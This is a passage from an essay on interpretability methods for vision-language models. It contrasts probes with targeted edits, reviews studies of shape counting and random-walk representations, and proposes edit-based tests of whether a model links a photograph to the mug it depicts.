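*A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) cites a real counterpart to the invented probe with 95% accuracy. Lepori and colleagues gave language models sequences from a random walk around a hidden arrangement of states, like a record of someone wandering around a town. The models' internal activity came to mirror the arrangement, but they largely failed to use it. A researcher who looked only at the probe, or only at the match between the activity and the arrangement, would have overestimated what the models could do.

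Singh and colleagues studied a related failure with shapes. They wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums one line at a time, in shuffled order. They asked models to count the shapes of each kind from either the drawing or the program's text. Two families of vision-language models did well with the drawings. They did far worse with the text, no better than the language models they were built from.

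Probes gave no sign that the vision-language models had an unused visual record of the shapes when they processed the programs. The probes found about as much information about the shapes in the plain language models as in the ones with vision training. They found less in networks with random parameters, so they were detecting something the models had learned, but not from processing images.

Singh and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training one of the models to produce, from the text of a program, the internal activity that the drawing would have caused. Its counts from text improved substantially, although this training never included the number of shapes. The model's ability to handle drawings therefore helped it with text once training had connected the two.

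In the mug test, a model has to combine an image with a note about the mug's colour. It could encode both correctly and still fail to combine them, in which case better vision would not help.

### What to look for

To represent a photograph as a photograph of a particular mug, a network would need separate codes for the vehicle (the photograph) and the subject (the mug), and a link from the first to the second that its answers depend on. None of the experiments above tested for all of this, but there is some evidence for the separate codes. The look-alike direction in CLIP may be part of the vehicle code. The edits in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* are some evidence for a subject code, because they changed which object a vision-language model named in one part of an image.

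The proposed edits below would test each part. Each should change one answer and leave another the same, which would help show that the edit hasn't simply disrupted the model.

| Part | Edit | Should change | Should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | The photograph becomes a solid object | Could anyone pour coffee out of it? | What colour is it? |
| Subject | A blue mug becomes green, next to a green photograph of it | Did the photograph get the mug's colour wrong? | What colour does the photograph show? |
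| Link | The photograph becomes a photograph of the mug on the right, not its double on the left | Which mug has a star on its back? | Does the photograph show a star? |
| Direction | The link between two prints runs the other way | Which print would show a scratch that had always been on the other? | Are both objects prints? |

In the test for the link, the two mugs look identical from the front, and a note says which one is in the photograph. A probe would be almost worthless here because the note contains the word "left" or "right", and the probe could score 100% by reading that word off the model's activity. In Garg's terms, the floor is as high as the ceiling. An edit is more informative, especially if it also changes the answers to questions the researchers didn't use to find the link. For example, if the photograph shows a chipped handle and the edit switches the link to the mug on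 the right, the model should attribute the chip to that mug. Song and colleagues used the same reasoning when they tested their mark on new kinds of question.

The edit for direction uses a photograph of a photograph. Someone photographs a print, then puts the new print next to the old one. Both are flat sheets of paper showing the same mug, so a code for flatness can't be used to tell which is the picture of the other. If the first print had been scratched before it was photographed, the second would show the scratch, but a scratch on the second print wouldn't appear on the first. A model that treated the prints only as two matching objects would have no direction for the edit to reverse.

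If all four edits worked in a wide range of scenes, the twins response would no longer explain the model's behaviour. A failure would be much harder to interpret. The model might have no such link, or it might work out the answer from scratch for each question without storing a link. Researchers might also be looking for the link in the wrong form. Linear probes for black and white discs missed most of what the Othello network had encoded, until Nanda and colleagues probed instead for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.
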